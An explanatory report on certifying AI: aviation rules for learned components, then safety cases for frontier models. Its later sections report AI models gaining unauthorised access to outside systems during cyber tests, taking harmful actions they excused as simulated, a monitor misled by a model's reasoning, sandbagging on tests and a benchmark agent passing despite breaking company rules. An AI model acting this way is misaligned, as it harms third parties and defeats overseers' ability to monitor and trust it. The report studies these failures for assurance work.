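The EU's AI Act has been law since 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements on technical documentation, data and human oversight. IntuitionLabs, a technology company and not an official source, gives the latest dates for these to apply as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside the regulated products in Annex I.

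In aviation, the Act takes effect through EASA's own rules, as EASA (2026) describes in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal is generic, and a second notice has to connect it to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned the second notice for 2026. The conference paper, from September 2026, lists neither a second notice nor any adopted specifications.

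Until there are rules, suppliers work from EASA's concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or acts under their oversight. A proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user may be absent. Consultation on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA can apply this guidance to a particular product by writing special conditions for it.

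The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International is writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The report on use cases is due six months later, so the first suppliers to use the standard may not have worked examples.

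The FAA has a strategy for learned components but no dedicated rules. Its existing regulations require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the agency expects those regulations to be adequate for learned components too, but suppliers lack an agreed way to show that they comply.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Scope |
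|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | High-risk AI in many fields |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | General requirements for AI in aviation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Assistance to people, and action under their oversight |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Draft | Adds further techniques and advanced automation |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft standard | Offline supervised learning, up to level C |
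| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Principles and plans for AI on aircraft |

### Low-criticality functions first

EASA will at first refuse learned components at design assurance levels A and B, where a failure could kill people. It will also accept only components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. These limits appear in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the two authorities by three industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The draft standard ED-324 has the same limits, so a supplier cannot use it for a function that the hazard analysis assigns to level A or B.

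The cap makes sense given the limits of testing. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours, and a supplier can show with 95% confidence that a component meets that limit by testing it for 3,000 hours without a failure. The limit for major failures, which lead to level C, requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which is much harder to achieve, and the limit for catastrophic failures requires 3 billion, which is infeasible. An assessor cannot make up for the missing hours by reading a neural network's design and code.

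The level depends on the function's role in the aircraft as well as on the task. In Pai's example, a system warns the crew when it detects a "No Entry" sign while the aircraft taxis. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure. Pai's analysis excludes the system's automatic braking. A supplier who wanted approval for the braking would have to consider what happens when the aircraft brakes without reason, and might arrive at a higher level with the same neural network.

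The type of aircraft matters too. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause a loss of control. It wants experience from such aircraft before it allows learned components in more critical functions on airliners.

A low level is justified only if people actually act as the main safeguard. Suppose pilots miss one "No Entry" sign in 1,000 and the system misses one in 5,000. If the misses are independent, both fail at one sign in 5 million. If pilots start to rely on the warning and miss one sign in 100, both fail at one in 500,000, ten times as often as the safety assessment assumed. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

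Levels are also based on a narrow kind of harm, the effect of a failure on the aircraft. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a certification process for level D and try it on Air Sight, a network that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles for the crew of a surveillance aircraft. Air Sight is level D because its failure has only a minor effect on the aircraft. But the researchers also expect its output to influence tactical decisions, and a civilian vehicle mislabelled as military could be in much greater danger than the aircraft.

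### What learning assurance asks for

EASA calls its main body of evidence "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and performs well on new inputs. The supplier has to describe the operating conditions, justify the data, document the training and test the result on independent data. Both EASA and the ED-324 committee draw this process as a W, which joins a second V for data and training to the conventional V that runs from requirements down to the code and back up through the tests.

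The table pairs conventional evidence with its closest substitute. The pairing is an inference from the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the examples apply it to the pedestrian detector.

| Conventional evidence | Nearest replacement | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements for the code | Requirements for the training, validation and test data | How many images must show rain |
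| Links from requirements to lines of code | A record of how each version came from its data and training | The images, labels and settings behind version 12 |
| Code review | Explanations for developers and assessors | A map of the pixels that most affected an answer |
| Structural coverage | Performance on independent data, and a limit on how much worse it could be on new data | The miss rate on streets that the developers never used |
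| Evidence that the executable matches the source code | Evidence that the installed network behaves like the trained one | The same images run on both computers |

The last row deals with errors introduced by converting a trained network. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a smaller one in the vehicle, for example by rounding its weights. SMIRK, the braking system in the simulator, reports a pedestrian when the network's score is above 0.448. If rounding reduced a score from 0.450 to 0.446, SMIRK would not report the pedestrian, even if every line of the installed code were correct. DO-178C still applies to that code. The ED-324 committee wants the converted network compared with the trained one separately, after the supplier has integrated the converted network into the larger system.

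EASA's requirement for a limit on performance with new data, called a generalisation bound, is the hardest in the table. Statistical learning theory offers one that needs only the training data. With probability 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here *n* is the number of independent training images and *H* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A detector with 20 million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 640 million possible versions, so ln H is about 444 million. With 100,000 images, the square root is about 47. An error rate can never be more than 1, so the bound is true but doesn't limit the error rate.

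A separate test set works much better because the network was not fitted to it, so H is 1 and ln H is 0. With 10,000 independent test images and δ = 0.001, the true error rate is at most 1.9 percentage points above the measured one. This holds only if new images come from the same mix of situations as the test images, which the supplier must also show. EASA expects a combination of testing and theory, and has sponsored a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods.

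Authorities may also require a target failure rate for learned components, a requirement that DO-178C dropped. Pai expects them to set one in addition to a level of rigour, and EASA's guidance already proposes connecting safety targets to the network's measured performance. This is reasonable if the supplier also states the conditions in which the measured rate applies.

### How much explanation is enough

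The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules on explanation than EASA proposes. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the EASA notice, the association calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their decisions. It also wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions.

EASA asks for as much explanation as the use requires. A developer needs enough to find errors, and a pilot needs enough to know when to distrust the output. If nobody can fully explain the network, the supplier has to add other safety measures.

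The association's position would exclude nearly every network that works on camera images, including ones that might prevent accidents. EASA's position is more workable, but it could allow weak explanations. For example, a map of influential pixels may show that the detector responded to a person's legs, but not whether it would have found the same person in a wheelchair. An assessor should use such maps to find mistakes and give them little weight as evidence that there are none.

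### Records of the process or measurements of the result

The FAA has a different objection to the draft ED-324. It thinks the standard concentrates too much on how the supplier develops the component and too little on the finished component. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that a supplier should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

| Characteristic | Question for the pedestrian detector |
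|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outputs match the labels? |
| Behaviour | What does it do within its operating conditions, and what does it do outside them? |
| Expected error | How often will it miss a pedestrian in use? |
| Confidence | How reliable is that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | Does slight blur change the answer? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every kind of valid input? |

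This is the old question of product versus process evidence. The FAA is right that a poor detector can have perfect training records. But assessors need those records to judge whether the measurements are valid. If the developers had trained the detector on the test images, the expected error would be misleadingly low, and only the data records could show that this had happened.

Some of the six are also much easier to show for a network with a few measured inputs. Five inputs divided into ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations, and a program can check that the data include all of them. A 28-by-28 image of black or white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. For a camera, "complete" data can only mean data that cover every situation on a list people have written.

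A supplier selling in both markets may have to satisfy each authority separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the duplicated work could cost so much that companies give up on the technology. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, so they have an interest in a common process. Their concern is still plausible for a low-criticality function whose benefits may be modest.

### The FAA's agreement on a cruise-level adviser

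One supplier, Collins Aerospace, has obtained the FAA's agreement on how to certify a neural network. Collins wanted to use a compact network to replace a computationally demanding algorithm in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is level D. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial.

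The FAA handled it with an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a question that existing guidance does not cover. Collins began by submitting a summary of its evidence:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operating conditions
- the datasets, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and how it had trained the network
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of the function

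The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy its regulations. The paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only a small part of a larger system, it was not held to a lower standard.

The public can learn only a limited amount from this. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, name the kinds of evidence but give no error rate, dataset size or pass mark. Another supplier can therefore see which subjects to cover but not how good the results have to be. Bezzecchi and colleagues also conclude that the project showed existing processes can certify machine learning, which goes a little too far. An approved issue paper settles how to show compliance, and they do not report that the FAA went on to authorise a product.

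The case is also easier than it may look, because the network imitates an existing algorithm. Engineers could presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any test input, but no algorithm can supply it for a new street scene. The agreement is good evidence that the FAA will accept a learned component in an advisory role, but weak evidence about the pedestrian detector.

The FAA also cites the collision-avoidance standard ACAS X as an example of machine learning in aviation. Its developers replaced scenario-specific rules with risk models produced through machine learning. In the version for unmanned aircraft, the result was originally a 2-gigabyte table, which researchers later compressed into neural networks. A program can look up every entry in such a table, even though it is too long for a person to read. Machine learning can therefore be easier to accept when engineers can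 exhaustively check what it produces before installing it in the aircraft.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's paper of September 2026 names no approved product.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a more general alternative to DO-178C for software that existing standards do not suit. The supplier would argue that the product has three Overarching Properties, which Michael Holloway, one of the NASA researchers who reconstructed the reasoning in DO-178C, defined in 2019:

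- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because nobody can identify which parts of it the specification does not require. In the hand-written code, an assessor could identify the line about −20 °C as such a part.

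A group led by GE looked for a way around this in a study that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. Their paper, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks use images from three cameras, on the nose and both wings, to work out how far the aircraft is off the centre line and at what angle. The researchers assumed level A, which is higher than EASA or the draft ED-324 would accept, to test their method severely.

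The argument for innocuity relies partly on safeguards outside the network. Engineers must list every way the network could contribute to a dangerous outcome and write a requirement to control each one, either within the component or in the equipment that receives its output. A filter keeps out images unlike the training data. No filter can catch the network's errors on ordinary images, so the flight management system must announce a failure if the three position estimates all disagree for ten cycles in a row. Conventional standards can cover this surrounding equipment.

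The comparison between cameras would expose a fault in one of them but may not expose a mistake they share. If all three networks had learned from images of dry runways, they might agree on the same wrong line when the runway was wet. As worded, the requirement also does nothing if two wrong estimates agree and the correct one differs. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can hardly prove that their list of failures is complete.

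The paper also leaves open how a supplier should show that each premise of the argument is true. It is therefore a useful plan for a safety case, but most of the evidence still has to be produced. It is most useful for showing which requirements apply to the network and which apply to the equipment around it.

### A score for low-criticality components

Sridhar and colleagues want software to do much of the checking, because people cannot manually review huge datasets each time a component changes. Their process combines automated checks with manual reviews and scores the component out of 100. A score of 90 or more is "optimal assurance", 80 to 90 is "strong", and anything below 60 is "insufficient".

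In the Air Sight trial, the checks found that some images had no record of light or weather, that noise made the network less accurate, and that users struggled to interpret its output in fast-changing situations. The project also had no structured procedure for updates after certification. An assessor could act on each of these findings.

The total score is less useful because it is a weighted average of the scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. With equal weights, a component that scored 55 for verification and 95 for each of the other three would total 85, or "strong assurance", although its verification alone would be "insufficient". Graydon and Holloway had already found that several techniques for calculating confidence hide bad evidence in this way. A minimum score for each process would prevent the worst cases.

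### Approving updates

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A supplier can complete the evidence for a learned component before release. But a learning component would soon differ from the one the assessor examined, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic, and EASA's proposal rules out learning during operation.

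Suppliers may still collect data in service, retrain the component and release a new version. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version, which limits how often a supplier can update. The agency says future methods should keep this work in proportion to the change. EASA also asks for an impact analysis if the network moves to a different computer, since the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

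In the US, manufacturers of medical devices can have some changes authorized in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests that each must pass and the possible effects on safety. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan.

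For the pedestrian detector, such a plan might permit retraining on more images from the same camera. A good plan would limit the total miss rate, the miss rate for each group, and the number of newly missed pedestrians. Requiring only that the total miss rate not rise would be too weak. Suppose the old version missed 300 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 280, including 90 whom the old version detected. The total has fallen, but if most of those 90 are road workers, the update has made the car more dangerous for that group.

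### Three routes to acceptance

Authorities require evidence about a learned component even when the supplier limits what it does or surrounds it with conventional safeguards. Collins limited its network to giving advice and still had to provide evidence about the data, the training and the results. EASA likewise does not relax its requirements merely because a learned component is part of a larger system.

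Limiting a learned component's role is the only approach so far backed by an agreement, and it works well for advice that people have time to consider. It would be of little use for automatic emergency braking, which has to act when the driver has not. A system that only sounded a warning would be easier to approve, but it would not help a driver who had no time to react.

Conventional safeguards are better at preventing the car from braking on a clear road than at ensuring it brakes for a pedestrian. The car can require a radar to confirm what the network reports before it brakes, and engineers can write, review and test that rule like any other. But the rule cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed. The supplier could let the radar alone trigger braking for any large object close ahead, but metal bridges would then cause more false alarms. Some pedestrians would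 still go undetected, because a person reflects radar much more weakly than a van does.

For those people, the supplier has to rely on evidence about the network. That is the least mature of the three routes, and both EASA and the ED-324 committee currently accept it only up to level C. Under aviation's rules, a car's detector would probably need a higher level than that, because its failure could kill a pedestrian.

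## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The pedestrian detector has one task, and its supplier can describe the roads where the car will drive. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Researchers call the most capable ones frontier models. The suppliers of general-purpose models, usually called developers, cannot list everything that people will ask a model to do, so a safety case has no fixed use to start from. The claim about the braking function covered public roads at up to 130 km/h, whereas the operating conditions for a public chatbot include almost anything a person can type.

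Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and it gains many abilities that nobody specified. Engineers who analyse the hazards before training have to guess which abilities will appear. More can appear after release, when users connect the model to new tools or find better ways of instructing it.

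Frequent model updates make safety evidence go out of date. A carmaker decides when to change its braking software, but a hospital that builds a record-keeping tool on another company's model may not control, or even notice, changes to that model.

### Claims, arguments and seven families of evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Sung Une Lee and colleagues, reviews 112 studies collected up to August 2025 to see how people write safety cases under these conditions. Lionel Briand co-wrote both this paper and the 2014 review of safety evidence.

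One taxonomy divides the claims in safety cases into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, or at least as safe as another. A constrained claim is that it is safe within set limits, for example when it handles only text from internal documents. A capability-based claim is that the system cannot do something dangerous, because it lacks the ability or because controls prevent it.

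Six types of argument can support these claims. The examples are for a bank's chatbot:

| Argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Filters, access limits and human review each work, and together they cover the risks |
| Comparative | It gives wrong advice no more often than the bank's staff |
| Risk-based | The estimated rate of harmful advice is below the bank's limit |
| Causal | Engineers found out why it leaked an account number and removed the cause |
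| Capability-oriented | It has no means of moving money |
| Normative | The bank followed a recognised standard |

The seven families of evidence are much broader than the 49 types in the 2014 classification. The counts below show how many studies explicitly use each family, and one study can count in several. The last column is an inference from the two classifications.

| Family | Studies | Closest types from 2014 |
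|---|---|---|
| Empirical: tests, simulated attacks, user studies | 42 | The 13 kinds of test result |
| Model-based: calculated risks and simulations | 20 | Risk analysis and simulation results |
| Expert-derived: structured professional judgement | 18 | Reviews and inspections |
| Operational: logs, monitoring, audit records | 17 | Service history, records of work done |
| Formal methods: proofs and static analysis | 14 | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis |
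| Comparative: results against a person or another system | 8 | None |
| Mechanistic: explanations of how the model works inside | 6 | None |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what a finished system does. The seven families include none for design specifications, development plans or staff competence, which the 2014 catalogue listed separately. They also include none for training data, the most obvious omission from that catalogue. An assessor who used the families as a checklist could therefore forget to ask how the developer made the model.

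The counts are also rough. For example, the review lists SMIRK, the simulated braking system, under operational and field data. The order of the families is more reliable, since empirical evidence has twice as many studies as any other family.

Lee and colleagues found that many comparative claims did not establish whether the baseline itself was safe. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release, a serious omission because these products change often.

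### An AI reviewer for government tenders

The case study in the same paper shows how a comparative claim works. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, replaced one of them in a pilot. No bid has a provably correct score, so the researchers claimed only that a person and the model were at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

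On 200 synthetic bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent with each other 3.0% of the time, and the human and AI reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The researchers had set a limit of 5% and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system with continued monitoring.

That conclusion is too strong. If the rates are shares of the 200 bids, the human and AI reviewers disagreed on five or six of them. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would then be between 5% and 6%, just above the limit. The paper also gives figures only for inconsistency, although the claim includes safety and fairness. If the model and the human reviewer both favoured well-known companies, they would agree more often while treating small companies unfairly.

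The comparison is still useful because it makes the government state what it accepts today. Nobody had certified the two human reviewers.

### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Research on safety cases for frontier models has concentrated on catastrophic harm. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

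Inability is the simplest of these. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case in which the developer names dangerous capabilities and shows that the model has none of them, though it does not claim that such a case would be sufficient. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked the idea out in detail for cyberattacks. In simplified form, their argument is:

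```
The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk
├─ It poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack
│     Evidence: monitoring, a revision plan, an emergency plan
└─ It poses no unacceptable risk of known kinds of attack
   └─ It cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding
      and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure
      ├─ Results are below the threshold on tests of finding flaws
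      ├─ Results are below the threshold on tests of exploiting flaws
      ├─ The tests and thresholds are adequate
      └─ The testers drew out the model's full ability
```

The developer starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that cannot help with these probably cannot help with harder ones. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, and the tree shows only one of these combinations.

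Nobody can test the model on a real power grid, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises as proxy tasks. In each exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the text or does not.

The developer bases the threshold on people's scores. Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 5% of the tasks and apprentices solve 30%. Non-experts who also use the model must then score clearly below 30%. The developer must also test the model working by itself, because an attacker could build an automated agent more capable than a person chatting with the model.

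The number of tasks also matters. If non-experts using the model solve 8 of 40 tasks, they score 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 35%, so the result does not show that their true rate is below 30%.

Goemans and colleagues list ways in which the argument could fail:

| Part of the argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Choice of attacks | Governments keep some methods secret, so the developer does not know about them |
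| Proxy tasks | Commercial pressure leads testers to choose tasks that the model does badly |
| Thresholds | Volunteers in an experiment are less determined than real attackers |
| Full ability | Attackers have better training data or tools than the testers |
| New kinds of attack | Harm spreads faster than the developer can respond, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw the model |

The branch on new attacks is the weakest. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that it goes from a claim to evidence without an argument connecting them. They are right, and the missing argument would be hard to supply. Monitoring and emergency plans limit the damage from an attack but do not show that the model cannot enable one. The plans also fail if the developer has released the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

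### Models that have outgrown the argument

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, and that attacks by a model acting alone were still speculative. Such attacks have since happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and no person directed the models during them.

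The incidents do not measure how much a non-expert would gain from these models, but a developer could hardly argue that a model able to do this by itself cannot help with the easiest attacks. The safety case for such models therefore has to rest on safeguards instead. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous cyber requests in released products would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The testers had run the models without these classifiers, as is normal in tests of cyber ability.

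Inability arguments can still work for weaker models and for abilities that a model clearly lacks. A developer who relies on such an argument needs another ready, because the next model may exceed the capability threshold.

### Hidden ability and recognised tests

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model. Better instructions, extra tools or further training on examples can raise a score greatly. A model that solves 20% of the tasks with simple instructions might solve 35% with a well-designed set of tools and pass the 30% threshold. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their methods until no known approach is expected to produce a large gain. They also recommend cautious thresholds, since an attacker may know a method that the testers do not.

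A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on correct solutions, because this would make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability. They acknowledge that this can fail if the examples are poor.

Sandbagging requires a model to recognise that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test of abilities and recognising a test of what the model will refuse to do, and links the first with compliance. The two can distort results in opposite directions, since a model that suspects a safety test may refuse a request it would carry out for a real user, while one that suspects an ability test may carry out a request it would otherwise refuse.

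It is difficult to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers had another language model check each response and its reasoning for signs of recognition, and told it not to count a refusal alone as a sign. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is only weak evidence that the results reflect how it behaves outside tests.

Tests that score only the outcome miss some failures. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, studied 456 runs of AI agents that handled customer service for a telephone company. In one run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and still passed. The benchmark marked 231 runs as failures. Adding three checks, on company rules, the reasons for each action and early warning signs, raised the number of flagged runs to 407.

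Some of these flags may be false alarms. Huang points out that the other 49 runs do not prove good behaviour, because every check has blind spots. Huang therefore classifies each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. An assessor would learn more from these classifications than from a pass rate.

### False assumptions about the test setting

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Nobody had adequately checked that the model was offline, which was a basic assumption of the tests, just as the completeness of the hazard log was an assumption in the braking case.

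Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had often described their surroundings as simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. When researchers replayed part of the most serious incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

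The same reasoning misled a second safeguard, one of Anthropic's monitors, which is itself a language model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A safety case that counted the model's good intentions and the monitor as independent protections would have overstated the confidence they provide.

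Tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of being both simulated and real. Anthropic has since built such an exercise. In it, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident, took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

Those figures are hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model had stated, correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake. The exercise shows that the models will do harmful things in what they take to be a simulation, which matters because they can mistake a real setting for a simulated one. It doesn't show how often they would do the same in a setting they took to be real. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary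 use.

Small tests are likely to miss rare behaviour. During the training of Claude Mythos 5, about 0.025% of episodes included reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused as part of a simulation. At that rate, one in 4,000, a test of 150 runs would have less than a 4% chance of including even one such episode.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

With each major model, developers usually publish a system card that reports test results and known risks. Some also publish a framework for managing severe risks. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with a third version, saying it wanted to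 make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the edition in force since July, has rules for the content, publication and redaction of Risk Reports and for their external review. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that helps govern it the power to request such a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic published the full record of the most serious one and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to records and staff. Outsiders can learn more from the full record than from a summary because they can check the company's reading of it.

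GovAI describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

| Measure | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025, voluntary) | Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the remaining risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
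| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Large developers have similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill, September 2025) | Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced system |

The EU report is the closest to a safety case, because the developer must give reasons as well as results and state when those reasons would no longer hold. But unlike aviation rules, the code and the two state laws do not require official approval before release. The Senate bill comes closer to requiring it.

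### Whether safety cases are premature

Goemans and colleagues, who support safety cases, wrote in 2024 that a case covering every risk over a frontier model's whole life did not seem feasible, and offered their template as one building block. They thought an imperfect case would still make developers reason more carefully and reveal where people disagree.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks writing safety cases could worsen researchers' judgement, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. This is Leveson's objection about confirmation bias, and it has more force here. A carmaker with a weak argument can add a sensor or test for another year. A developer who cannot show that a model is safe may know of no remedy, and competitors continue in the meantime, so the developer is under more pressure to accept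 a weak argument. A risk report avoids part of this problem because its authors can conclude that the risk is high.

Feakins and colleagues think that developers have borrowed too little from safety engineering. Most safety cases for frontier models justify only the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They would have the safety case cover a model from the first design decisions until the developer withdraws it.

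Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5 supports the view that a safety case should cover training decisions as well as the finished model. The company trained two versions, one with early exercises that taught the model to accept legitimate limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. A safety case that included this decision would have required someone to explain why a small drop in the scores was acceptable.

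Extending the case leaves open which harms it should cover. Some frontier safety cases cover only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. In conventional practice, it would count as a hazard much earlier, with an integrity level matched to the likely severity. Their example argument covers only two dangers, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it illustrates the structure of a safety case but does not show that any particular model is safe.
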